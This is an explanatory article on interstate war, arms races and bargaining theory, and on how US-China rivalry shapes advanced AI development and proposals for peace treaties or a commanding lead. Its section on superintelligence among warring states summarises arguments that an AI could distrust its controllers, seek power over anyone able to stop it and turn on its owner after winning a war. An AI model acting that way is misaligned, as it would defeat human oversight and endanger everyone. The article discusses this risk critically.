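# War between states and the development of advanced AI

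## War between states, arms races and advanced AI

States arm against each other, and the most powerful now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to help determine which states are strong. Their rivalry affects how fast companies and governments build advanced AI, where they build it, and how careful they are. The technology may in turn change how often states fight and how their wars go. Researchers and officials disagree about how to manage the instability that AI brings. Some think states must first use less force against each other, and others think rivals can manage it while they remain armed and hostile.

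Interstate armed conflict is fighting between the armed forces of two or more states. In a civil war, a government fights an organised group for control of all or part of its own country. Most armed conflicts are civil wars, so an overall rise in war may have little to do with how states treat each other.

### What the counts of war measure

Most researchers take their yearly conflict numbers from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force and at least 25 people die in battle within a calendar year. A conflict is interstate if there are governments on both sides. UCDP calls a conflict a war once it causes 1,000 battle deaths in a year. The other standard dataset,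 Correlates of War, uses the same threshold but applies it to any twelve-month period.

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, more than in any other year in its data, which start in 1946. Thirteen of them were wars, the most since 1992. Eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023, and the other 57 were civil conflicts. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists the eight conflicts between states: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Israel's separate conflicts in Syria and in Yemen, and the fighting of the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis.

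Organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025. Roughly 76,500 of them died in one-sided attacks on civilians, above all in Sudan, and 14,500 in clashes between non-state groups. The other 153,000 or so died in conflicts that involved a state, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) uses the same Uppsala data. Its web page for Rustad (2026), *Conflict trends*, gives a total of more than 255,000 deaths, but the paper's executive summary gives about 245,000, which agrees with Uppsala's figure. Rustad also finds that the past five years brought more battle deaths than the previous twenty, and notes that the rise in interstate conflict continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran.

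This kind of count measures how many separate disputes turned deadly, so a border clash with 25 deaths counts as much as the war in Ukraine. UCDP tallies deaths by calendar year, so thirty deaths between June and September make a conflict, but thirty spread from November to February may not. Its battle figures leave out deaths from hunger and disease, so the true toll of a war is higher. The line between interstate and civil conflicts is also not always obvious. The codebook defines a government as whoever controls the capital, which would explain why the Houthis, who hold Sanaa, appear as a state party. When foreign troops join one side of a civil war, the conflict is still classed as civil, so two powers could back opposite sides in the same country without adding to the interstate count.

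None of the eight conflicts was between two great powers, the kind of war that writers on AI mostly worry about, as Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) observe in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. The data also exclude any crisis between nuclear powers that ends without fighting, and they do not establish why the number of conflicts rose. Therese Pettersson of UCDP told Bartlett that the trend began before the current US administration and that no single policy can explain it. With numbers as small as two and eight, a few border disputes are enough to produce a record.

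Military spending is a rough guide to what states are preparing for. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts the world total for 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 per cent of global economic output. Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row.

| State | Military spending, 2025 | Change on 2024, after inflation | Share of its economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | 3.1% |
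| China (estimate) | $336 billion | +7.4% | 1.7% |
| Russia (estimate) | $190 billion | +5.9% | 7.5% |

US military spending fell mostly because Washington approved no new supplementary money for Ukraine in 2025, and SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor. China has raised its spending for 31 years in a row, the longest streak in SIPRI's records. Military budgets are a poor measure of AI development, though, because they don't include private companies' investment in it.

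### Arms races, the security dilemma and deterrence

In an arms race, rival states build up military power in response to each other, as Algeria and Morocco are doing now. Algeria spent $25.4 billion on its military in 2025, up 11 per cent from the previous year and equal to a quarter of all government spending. Morocco spent $6.3 billion, up 6.6 per cent. SIPRI attributes both countries' spending largely to the tension between them, especially over Western Sahara. Military spending can also rise without an arms race, as it did in Nigeria, which raised its spending by 55 per cent in the same year amid insurgencies at home.

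A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make other states less safe, so that they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state wants war. Japan began a military build-up in 2022 out of concern about China and North Korea, and in 2025 it spent its procurement money largely on long-range weapons, including cruise missiles. Such missiles can be used either to respond to an attack or to start one. Chinese and North Korean planners cannot tell from the missiles alone which use Japan intends, so the cautious choice is to prepare for Japan to attack first.

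Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by convincing it that an attack would fail or bring it too much harm. South Korea's "three-axis" system against North Korea combines missile defence to blunt an attack, forces to retaliate for one, and the ability to strike first if South Korea believes an attack is imminent. The threat of a pre-emptive strike can recreate the security dilemma, because a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them early. Nuclear powers try to escape that pressure through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, which allows a state to wait.

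### War as a failed bargain

Rivals can arm and fear each other for decades without fighting, so neither an arms race nor a security dilemma is enough to explain a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states don't agree beforehand on roughly the outcome that fighting would bring, since war harms both sides. The bargaining model of war, which grew from this question, treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting.

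Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the winner would take everything. Each side would lose 0.1 from fighting, whether it won or not. The average value of war is therefore 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A does better in peace if it gets more than 0.5. B does better if it gets more than 0.3, which leaves less than 0.7 for A. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than war.

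In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the sum of the two costs. A change in relative strength moves the range without narrowing it. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the acceptable splits would lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and B would have to concede more. Lower costs narrow the range. If each side's cost were 0.02 and A's chance of winning were 0.6, only the splits between 0.58 and 0.62 would remain. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares intensely about a territory has low costs in this sense even if it expects heavy losses.

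The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory and that both sides know there is one. It also assumes that leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share, and that the parties can divide what they dispute. A throne or a holy city seems hard to divide, but Fearon answers that states can usually add money or concessions on other matters, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He treats each state as a single rational actor, so the model excludes leaders who deceive themselves and leaders who gain from war while their citizens suffer its harms, although he thinks the second group matters a great deal in practice.

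If a deal nearly always exists, something must keep states from reaching it. Fearon finds two main reasons.

One cause is private information. Each government knows things about its own weapons, plans and will to fight that the other does not. Suppose that A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B, which has a secret weapon, puts its own chance at 0.7. A will now accept no less than 0.5 and B no less than 0.6, which add up to more than there is to divide. B could tell A how strong it is, but A has little reason to believe it, because a weak B would say the same to get a better deal. On Fearon's account, private information leads to war only because each side has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. Otherwise, the states could resolve their ignorance by talking.

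The other reason is the commitment problem. A state cannot bind itself not to exploit power it gains later, because no higher authority enforces agreements between states. Even when both sides know all the relevant facts, a state may start a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger, because it cannot trust the rival to honour today's terms later. Fearon attributes such wars to this lack of a guarantee and argues that the rival's growth alone would not be enough to cause them.

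### Frontier AI in late 2026

AI may be heading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. "Advanced AI" is a broader term that includes any AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work, and the frontier systems (the most capable of their day) that lead towards it.

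Whether AGI already exists depends partly on how it is defined. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use a demanding definition, under which AI must match the most competent humans. They report that a few researchers believe AGI has arrived and that many now expect it within a decade. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, so expected timelines have shortened considerably in three years. AI coding agents already do crucial work in engineering new AI systems. Rendall and colleagues suggest that this is arguably the early stage of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If the loop ran fast enough, it would cause an "intelligence explosion", and superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas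 must go through procurement, production and everyday use, which all take time.

The two main contenders are the United States and China. President Donald Trump insists that "[w]e are leading China, and all others". In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has joined a race on those terms, since it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence. They also point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI systems can do are often unreliable. An American lead today is therefore hard to translate into military strength, and it does not guarantee that the United States will reach AGI first.

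### Influence in both directions

Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI, and that what works in one war spreads and pushes the great powers to compete harder. They describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge of what works. War may also make governments less careful, because a state under attack is short of time and people and may put a system into service before anyone knows whether it is safe. Kempkey and colleagues call this part of their argument the most speculative, and it applies only if the states and groups in these wars obtain highly capable AI. War can also set AI back, as the attacks on data centres in the Iran war suggest. Rivalry without fighting may be enough to change priorities, as the American talk of a Manhattan Project came in peacetime.

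AI affects the risk of war mostly through the two obstacles to a bargain that Fearon identified. Because AI is hard to count and easy to hide, two governments may disagree about who is stronger, and Rendall and colleagues warn that both could enter a war expecting to win it. The prospect of an intelligence explosion worsens the commitment problem, because a state might fear that its rival will soon gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers. Some analysts imagine AI that finds an enemy's missile submarines and so removes its second-strike capability. Fearon, writing about AI three decades after his theory of war, thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Even unfounded fears could make leaders quick to shoot in a crisis. Automation adds a further danger because it leaves people less time to decide.

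Overconfidence can also lead to war, though the bargaining model leaves it out. The Brookings essay *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* traces several wars to the belief that new technology would bring a quick victory, including Germany's trust in its railways and industry in 1914 and American trust in precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. The hope failed in most of the essay's cases, though the essay concedes that rapid victories sometimes happen. Leaders who think they are ahead in AI could make the same mistake.

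AI could also make peace easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues mention better monitoring of arms control agreements, judgement less affected by emotion, and new ways for states to make binding commitments, which would ease the problem Fearon described. Part of the dispute is how far these gains depend on trust between the states concerned.

At its centre is the question whether less war between states is a precondition for managing AI. A precondition is something without which one cannot reach a goal at all, as distinct from something that only makes the goal easier to reach. There are four main views on what states should do:

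- States must first fight less, because governments that expect war will go on treating AI as a weapon and will not accept restraints on it.
- One side, usually the United States with its allies, should keep a lead so commanding that no rival can challenge it.
- Rivals can keep each other in check by deterrence, for instance through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states threaten to sabotage any project aimed at AI dominance.
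- Armed and hostile states can agree on limits to AI, provided that each has some means of verification, that is, of checking whether the others keep to them.

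## The view that states must first fight less

The idea that people cannot safely control a dangerous technology until states stop fighting is older than AI. Albert Einstein applied it to the atomic bomb in 1945, and Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, apply it to superintelligence. Supporters of the view make three claims of different strength, often without separating them:

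- Less war is necessary. States that go on fighting each other cannot manage AI at all.
- Less war helps. States might manage AI without it, but their chances are worse.
- Less war should come first in time. States should secure peace before they turn to rules for AI.

A person can accept one of these and reject another. For example, someone might think that AI will never be safe among warring states and still want an immediate ban on AI weapons as a step towards peace.

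### The argument after the atomic bomb

Einstein held that war was inevitable "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power", a line that Time's *Einstein on Politics* quoted from an article of his in 1945. He wanted Washington to announce at once that it would give the secret of the bomb to a world government, with the United States and the Soviet Union among the founders, rather than to the United Nations (UN) or the Soviet Union. According to an October 1945 newspaper text in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, he thought that any government would be evil to some extent, but that without an agreed world government, wars would end with a single power dominating everyone else by force, which would be worse. Einstein therefore made the strongest of the claims, that peace was necessary and that the authority to keep it had to exist before states could share control of the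 weapon.

Einstein knew that a world government carried its own risks. In a 1947 article, reprinted in part in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he conceded that it could not let its members leave and might therefore face a civil war. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr doubted that there was much of a secret to hand over. In *The Atomic Issue* (1945), he pointed out that scientists had known the principles behind the bomb for decades and that only a fraction of the process was secret, so an international commission could not contain this knowledge.

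Ten years later, Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a more precise reason for thinking that control of weapons depends on peace. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) argues that states would break a ban on modern weapons once they were at war. Neither side would feel bound by its peacetime promises, and both would start making hydrogen bombs, since a side that held back would expect to lose. Much the same reasoning applies to AI. A government that had agreed to limit the training of AI systems would have a strong motive to drop the limit in a war it might lose.

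But the manifesto called for arms control before war was abolished, even though it said arms control would not last without peace. According to the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*, its two immediate aims on the way to abolishing war were an agreement between East and West and the renunciation of nuclear weapons as part of a general reduction in arms.

The reasoning behind this view also supports a narrower goal than abolishing war. A promise between two states breaks down when those two states fight each other, so a limit on AI agreed by the United States and China could survive border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia. The limit could also be useful while peace lasted, even if nobody expected it to survive a major war.

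### Why a superintelligence would be more dangerous among warring states

Carayannis and Draper take a premise from the AI researcher Yamakawa, who argued in 2019 that the lack of global peace is a risk factor for AGI. He reasons that conflict gives people a motive to misuse powerful technology, and that almost every state keeps an army because no state can confirm what another intends. He concludes that a society with such technology cannot last unless it keeps the peace.

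Carayannis and Draper describe two kinds of war. A state might use a superintelligence to fight for global domination, or the superintelligence might fight for domination on its own behalf.

A state would want a superintelligence because AI already contributes to intelligence gathering, logistics, cyber operations and command, and a superintelligence could improve all of them at once. The race to build one would tempt developers to take shortcuts on safety. It would also frighten rivals, and a nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished.

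Carayannis and Draper expect national leaders to override any attempt by engineers to give a superintelligence goals that serve everyone. One such proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have it act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. But leaders disagree about what humanity should want, and those in a bitter rivalry would rather have a weapon than a machine that helps everyone impartially. Their programmers would rewrite the machine's goals in a hurry, and the new goals would contradict the old ones. The superintelligence might then distrust the people who control it and treat them as adversaries.

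The paper relies on a 2018 analysis by Turchin and Denkenberger for its account of a war that the superintelligence starts itself. They argue that an AI whose goals have no limit in space or time has a reason to defeat anyone who could get in its way. This applies even to kind goals, since an AI with the goal of protecting everybody must first be able to overcome those who would stop it. Military work would give it weapons and practice, and it could turn on its owner after winning a war for them.

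This last argument only weakly supports a peace treaty. If unlimited goals are enough to make an AI seek power over its rivals, an AI built in a peaceful world would seek it too. Peace would give the AI fewer weapons and its builders more time, but they would still have to learn how to control it. The argument about politicians is better because it rests on how governments behave under threat rather than on a theory of how a superintelligence would reason.

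### What the two treaties would require

The Universal Global Peace Treaty would commit its members not to declare or wage war on other states. It specifically mentions nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, including war enhanced by AI. Members would take complaints of breaches to the UN. They would promise to gradually reduce casualties from armed conflict, using a running count of deaths to measure progress, and to include the treaty in peace education. Under an optional protocol, members would agree to end civil wars by negotiation, with a peace commission as arbitrator. The treaty would come into force once 40 UN members had ratified it, a threshold that Carayannis and Draper borrow from the ban on anti-personnel mines.

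A separate Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention would have 15 articles, like the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members would agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire cyberweapons, or weapons that use AGI or superintelligence. According to Carayannis (2023), the convention is not enough alone because a major power could conspire to avoid it. The peace treaty is meant as a "partial solution" to that problem. A state willing to cheat on a weapons ban might also cheat on a peace treaty, so the solution works only if peace removes the reason to cheat.

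Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, proposed an earlier, less demanding version of the treaty, with a largely symbolic main text and five optional protocols. Each member had to sign at least one protocol. One of them barred members only from declaring that a state of war existed, which governments hardly ever do now. The latest major cases Draper lists are from 2008 and 2012. A state could therefore have joined by signing only that protocol, without giving up any kind of fighting. The 2022 version puts the ban on interstate war into the treaty itself, so joining would commit a state to more, but governments would also have more reason to stay out.

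### Why states, or an AI, might comply

Some theorists of international law expect states to sign treaties to win approval and break them when compliance becomes burdensome. Carayannis and Draper answer with a 2017 study by Mantilla, who used British and American archives to study why the two governments joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. They report that Mantilla found considerable self-interest and an even more pervasive concern with reputation. American officials worried about "the court of public opinion", and they did not think that violations by other states would necessarily release the United States from its own obligations. British officials thought that a "civilized state" should lead on such a treaty. The United States also hoped to ratify before the Soviet Union, to deny it a propaganda victory, but failed to do so.

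Mantilla calls this mixture conforming instrumentalism, meaning that states join and obey treaties partly out of self-interest and partly to stand well with other states. Carayannis and Draper expect the same pressures to work for a peace treaty. A major power that sponsored it would quickly gain prestige and its opponents would lose some, if the terms were not too onerous.

That proviso matters because the Geneva Conventions govern how states treat people during a war but leave governments free to fight. Governments would give up far more by promising never to wage war, or not to build a weapon that a rival may be building in secret. Evidence from two governments and one set of treaties cannot show that concern for reputation would outweigh sacrifices of that size.

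The paper then applies the theory to the superintelligence. It would learn from the treaty that humanity wants peace, and might therefore question an order to conquer other countries. If its makers were a people who had fully accepted peace (the paper's example is Iceland), it would tend to refuse such an order. If it thought of itself as part of a community of states, it might fear disgrace for itself and its country. Carayannis and Draper suggest letting a young superintelligence sign the treaty, so that it would face worldwide retaliation if it broke its word. They call the treaty "likely the only social measure" that could dissuade it from a war for domination.

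Historical records could not provide evidence for this part of the theory. Carayannis and Draper accept that a superintelligence need not share human values. A machine that does not care what people think of it has no reason to fear disgrace. It might fear retaliation, but only while people could still harm it. Carayannis and Draper see little hope for much of humanity if the superintelligence has learned to view the world purely as a struggle for power.

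Despite the word "only", the paper mostly supports the claim that less war helps. It says the treaty would "partly" constrain the risk and treats the treaty as compatible with arms control. Under its proposal, states would not have to finish making peace before they regulate AI, since they could negotiate the weapons convention at the same time. However, the treaty would have to exist before the superintelligence it is supposed to influence.

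### A case against the military AI race

Some peace researchers now call for less than a general peace. Quaranto (2026), writing in *Peace Policy*, a publication of the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, responds to a strategy that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced in January to speed up America's "military AI dominance". Quaranto expects a winner-takes-all race to cost enormous sums and thinks it could make later wars and disasters more likely. The largest militaries want AI to have a greater role in command decisions, possibly including some aspects of managing nuclear weapons. Quaranto cites a study of war games in which AI-supported decisions tended towards aggressive escalation. This is a reason for caution, though war games cannot show how real leaders would use such systems.

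More than 120 countries support the goal of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. A small group of powerful countries, including the United States, opposes even discussing one. If these countries will not accept a treaty, Quaranto wants them to adopt voluntary safeguards, alone or in pairs, because rivals also have an interest in avoiding unintended escalation. He wants cooperation to start now and does not tell these countries to make peace first. His proposals could work between states that remain armed and hostile, so his case against the race is not evidence that peace is a precondition.

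### Peace may take longer than AI

Many researchers expect AGI within a decade, but campaigns for a treaty against war move slowly. In 2022 Carayannis and Draper wrote that their treaty needed much more work before anyone could present it to the UN Secretary-General. Wexler (2025) reports in *Engaging Global Leaders to Secure International Peace* that Project Enduring Peace, a separate campaign for a treaty to end war between nations, was still introducing itself to legislators and UN ambassadors in July 2025. The Peace Treaty Initiative's *Draft Articles of The Convention for the Support, Protection and Acceleration* (2026) have a narrower subject, negotiation and mediation in civil wars, but they are still a draft after more than five years of research and consultation.

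Carayannis and Draper's low threshold for ratification is one reply, since 40 states can act sooner than 193. But by their count about 36 UN members have no military forces, so the treaty could come into force almost entirely through ratifications by states that would not have fought a war anyway. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on cooperation in AI governance, gives a reason why such a start would not stop an arms race: if even one country begins to develop AI weapons, others have an incentive to follow, so only global agreements are useful for this purpose.

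Steps towards peace can be useful before anyone completes a treaty. Carayannis and Draper describe their proposal as a form of reassurance, in which a state signals that it means no harm and learns its rival's intentions from the response. Two governments could begin this without waiting for other states. If this made each a little less afraid of the other, their AI developers would be under less pressure to hurry.

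The objection most weakens the claim that peace should come first in time. Governments that postponed rules for AI until they had stopped fighting would probably get advanced AI with neither peace nor rules. The objection does not refute the claim that peace is necessary, because something necessary can also be slow to arrive. If peace is necessary, states would also have to slow AI down while they were still hostile. Anyone who thinks they could do that already accepts that some control of AI is possible without peace.

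### The law already forbids aggression

Article 2 of the UN Charter has required members since 1945 to refrain from the threat or use of force against other states, yet researchers at Uppsala counted eight conflicts between states in 2025. A prohibition on advanced AI might be no more effective.

Carayannis and Draper reply that the Charter allows self-defence and force endorsed by the Security Council, and does not "strongly symbolise peace". They argue that a treaty devoted to peace would make states' expectations of each other clearer, so a violator would meet more resistance. Draper more harshly calls the Charter "at best a workaround to war". States have largely stopped declaring war and now fight what lawyers call international armed conflicts.

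The new treaty would probably have the same weakness, because it sends complaints back to the UN, where any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto enforcement. The United States, China and Russia are permanent members, so the states with the most advanced AI could block action against themselves. Einstein's proposal for a world government at least addressed this problem. Such a government could enforce the promises that Fearon thinks states cannot guarantee themselves, though it would carry the dangers that Einstein admitted. A treaty that relies on reputation can only discourage states from breaking their promises.

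A law can be useful even if some states break it. Carayannis and Draper point out that only a minority of states are at war, and that states rarely violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, which had 183 and 193 parties when they wrote. These facts do not show how many wars or attacks the law prevented, since states may have held back for other reasons. They also fit poorly with the claim that peace is necessary, because states made these agreements, and have mostly kept them, while wars continued and rivals stayed armed.

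### AI might help to bring peace

Yamakawa thinks peace is necessary, but he does not expect it to come before advanced AI. Even with the UN and peacekeeping missions, people have not achieved full peace. He therefore proposes a society of AI agents that would arbitrate human conflicts. The system would have to run continuously and stably, be able to intervene, and rest on a minimum value that all of humanity could accept. Giovanardi argues that researchers should give as much attention to AI's potential for peace as to its risks, since they have studied the uses of technology for peace less systematically.

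Carayannis and Draper use Yamakawa's third condition to argue for their treaty, which would make world peace the common value on which the AI agents act. If they are right, some political agreement must come before the AI peacekeeper. Rivals would also have to trust it, and a government is unlikely to accept rulings from a machine that its enemy built. But states could agree on an arbitrator while their disputes continued, which is a much smaller step than ending war.

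AI could make war less likely even without acting as a judge. For example, better analysis of satellite images could let each government assess its rival's strength without taking the rival's word for it. This analysis would reveal less about a rival's AI than about its tanks.

AI could also make countries so rich that they would have more to lose by fighting. In the earlier example, state A had a 0.6 chance of defeating state B, war cost each side 0.1, and the acceptable deals gave A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory. If AI raised incomes so much that war would cost each side another 0.1 in lost production, that range would widen to between 0.4 and 0.8.

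Unequal progress could undo this gain. Suppose B expects AI to raise A's chance of winning to 0.9 within a few years. War would then be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 to B, so A could demand the whole territory and B would give it up without a fight. War today is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B. If B cares mainly about the years after A's rise, it does better to attack now than to wait and get nothing. It would prefer to wait only if its losses from fighting today exceeded 0.4, rather than the 0.2 assumed here. Abundance is therefore most likely to bring peace if it reaches both sides at about the same time, but a state racing for a decisive advantage is trying to reach it alone.

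## The view that one side should keep a commanding lead

Supporters of a commanding lead expect the strength of one state or alliance to keep the peace, and they would manage AI without waiting for states to fight less. Einstein feared a similar outcome, in which a single power ends wars by dominating everyone else. Supporters reply that superintelligence may give one state that much power anyway, so that state should be a democracy.

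### Why a lead might bring safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, because billions of automated scientists could work on weapons day and night and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against nuclear powers. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Fearon doubts that AI could overcome them.

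If one state is going to have this much power, it matters which state it is. Under a dictator, robot police and soldiers would obey a single leader perfectly, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. Coups and uprisings, which have removed past dictators, might never remove this one. Aschenbrenner says he does not know which values are right, and he trusts free societies more because they can discover and correct their mistakes, so his argument is not only that American values are better.

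He also thinks a lead can make development safer. Developers might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control their systems. A country two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't pause.

Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty during a close race, because a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were more stable, he argues, because both superpowers kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. He would rather have the United States negotiate once it is clearly winning. It would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the rivals would accept safety rules and limits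 on the spread of dangerous technology. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered states help with peaceful nuclear technology and had American military power behind it.

The safety argument depends on the size of the lead. An opinion article published by The Cipher Brief in 2026 estimates that the American lead in frontier models is two to three months, down from more than a year, despite strict controls on chip exports. This is only one estimate, and the gap could change before anyone builds superintelligence. But the estimate is close to the two months that Aschenbrenner thought would leave no margin for safety. He expected China to steal the key methods unless American companies greatly improved their security. Even a long lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use some of that time to make its systems safer.

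### The lead as American policy

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. The administration argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. It planned to speed up innovation, build more infrastructure and persuade other countries to adopt American AI. It also wanted stricter export controls on chips to keep rivals from benefiting from American investment. In the foreword, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

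This language could put off the allies the plan needs. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri points out that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. They fear that Washington will use its power over their technology as it has its power over trade.

The administration also views regulation differently from Aschenbrenner, who wanted a lead partly so that America could slow down without falling behind. Its plan includes research on controlling and evaluating AI, but it aims to remove regulation that slows companies down. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* reports that the administration also objects to "burdensome regulations" in international bodies and wants the United States to argue there for approaches that promote innovation.

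In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies disagreed openly about whether to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on companies to slow how fast their models become more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported a more controlled pace, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Altman had earlier urged democracies to keep ahead of "authoritarian AI", according to Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war*. Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared, because "whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he thought winning would itself help to address the risks.

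Many in Washington share his aim. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a congressional hearing in June at which members of both parties supported keeping the lead. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, dismissed calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. That is a reasonable objection to a pause by the United States alone, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in a bill the same day. It does not apply to Sanders's other proposal, that Trump and Xi Jinping negotiate a pause for both countries.

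### The case for a short race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps has a different reason for moving fast. She contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. She thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI, when states know that something powerful is coming but don't know how close their rivals are or what they intend. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer the uncertainty lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other.

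Kreps thinks AGI could then reduce the uncertainty. A government could use it to forecast the domestic effects of a blockade or how a rival would interpret a military move. If rivals ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would be less likely to misread each other in a crisis.

But she thinks speed is not enough, and that governments would also need to follow each other's progress through published test results and signs such as computing power and energy use. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She also wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, so her argument fits poorly with a plan for dominance.

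Kreps's nuclear example partly counts against her. Both superpowers had the bomb by 1949, but the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years later, so getting the bomb did not end the uncertainty. She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is less than ten years away, as many researchers now expect, hurrying would shorten the dangerous period by less. Hurrying would also leave governments less time to arrange the openness that she considers necessary. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is itself a danger because competitors cut corners on safety.

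### A lead gives rivals a reason to strike

The more power a lead would bring, the more reason a rival has to attack or sabotage the leader's AI projects, or to take greater risks to catch up. Aschenbrenner accepts this. He expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at first, and he wants to offer rivals a deal partly to avoid last-ditch sabotage. But he would offer it only once America was clearly winning, and a rival might strike before then. The rival would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a state that nobody could punish for breaking it, which is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem.

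*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the essay series, argues that presenting AI as a national security issue makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection helps explain how this could happen, because leaders act on their beliefs about AI even when those beliefs are wrong. The objection therefore holds even if Aschenbrenner overestimates superintelligence.

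An article in The Cipher Brief argues that no single threshold in AI gives a decisive or permanent advantage, and it favors Cold War arms control over the Manhattan Project as a model. If both governments believed there was no such threshold, China would have less reason to strike and the United States would have less reason to race.

### Could the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways to make the leader's promise believable. They consider a policy in which the United States commits not to threaten the survival of its adversaries, even if AI would make that easy. They compare it to points in the Cold War when the country designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some of its ability to win a nuclear war.

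Such a promise faces two obstacles. How America behaves now reveals little about how it would behave with vastly more power. Its intentions could also change, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the ones it has. Patell and Guest compare several ways to overcome these obstacles:

| Method | How it works | Could it make the promise credible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | The leader pays a cost later if it breaks its promise, such as damage to its reputation | Only if the cost is greater than the gain from domination |
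| Sunk costs | The leader pays now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment costs | The leader pays later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible costs | The leader pays now and recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Yes, if the cost is large enough |
| Foreclosure guarantees | The leader makes itself unable to break its promise | Yes, if rivals can verify it, but this is very hard to do |

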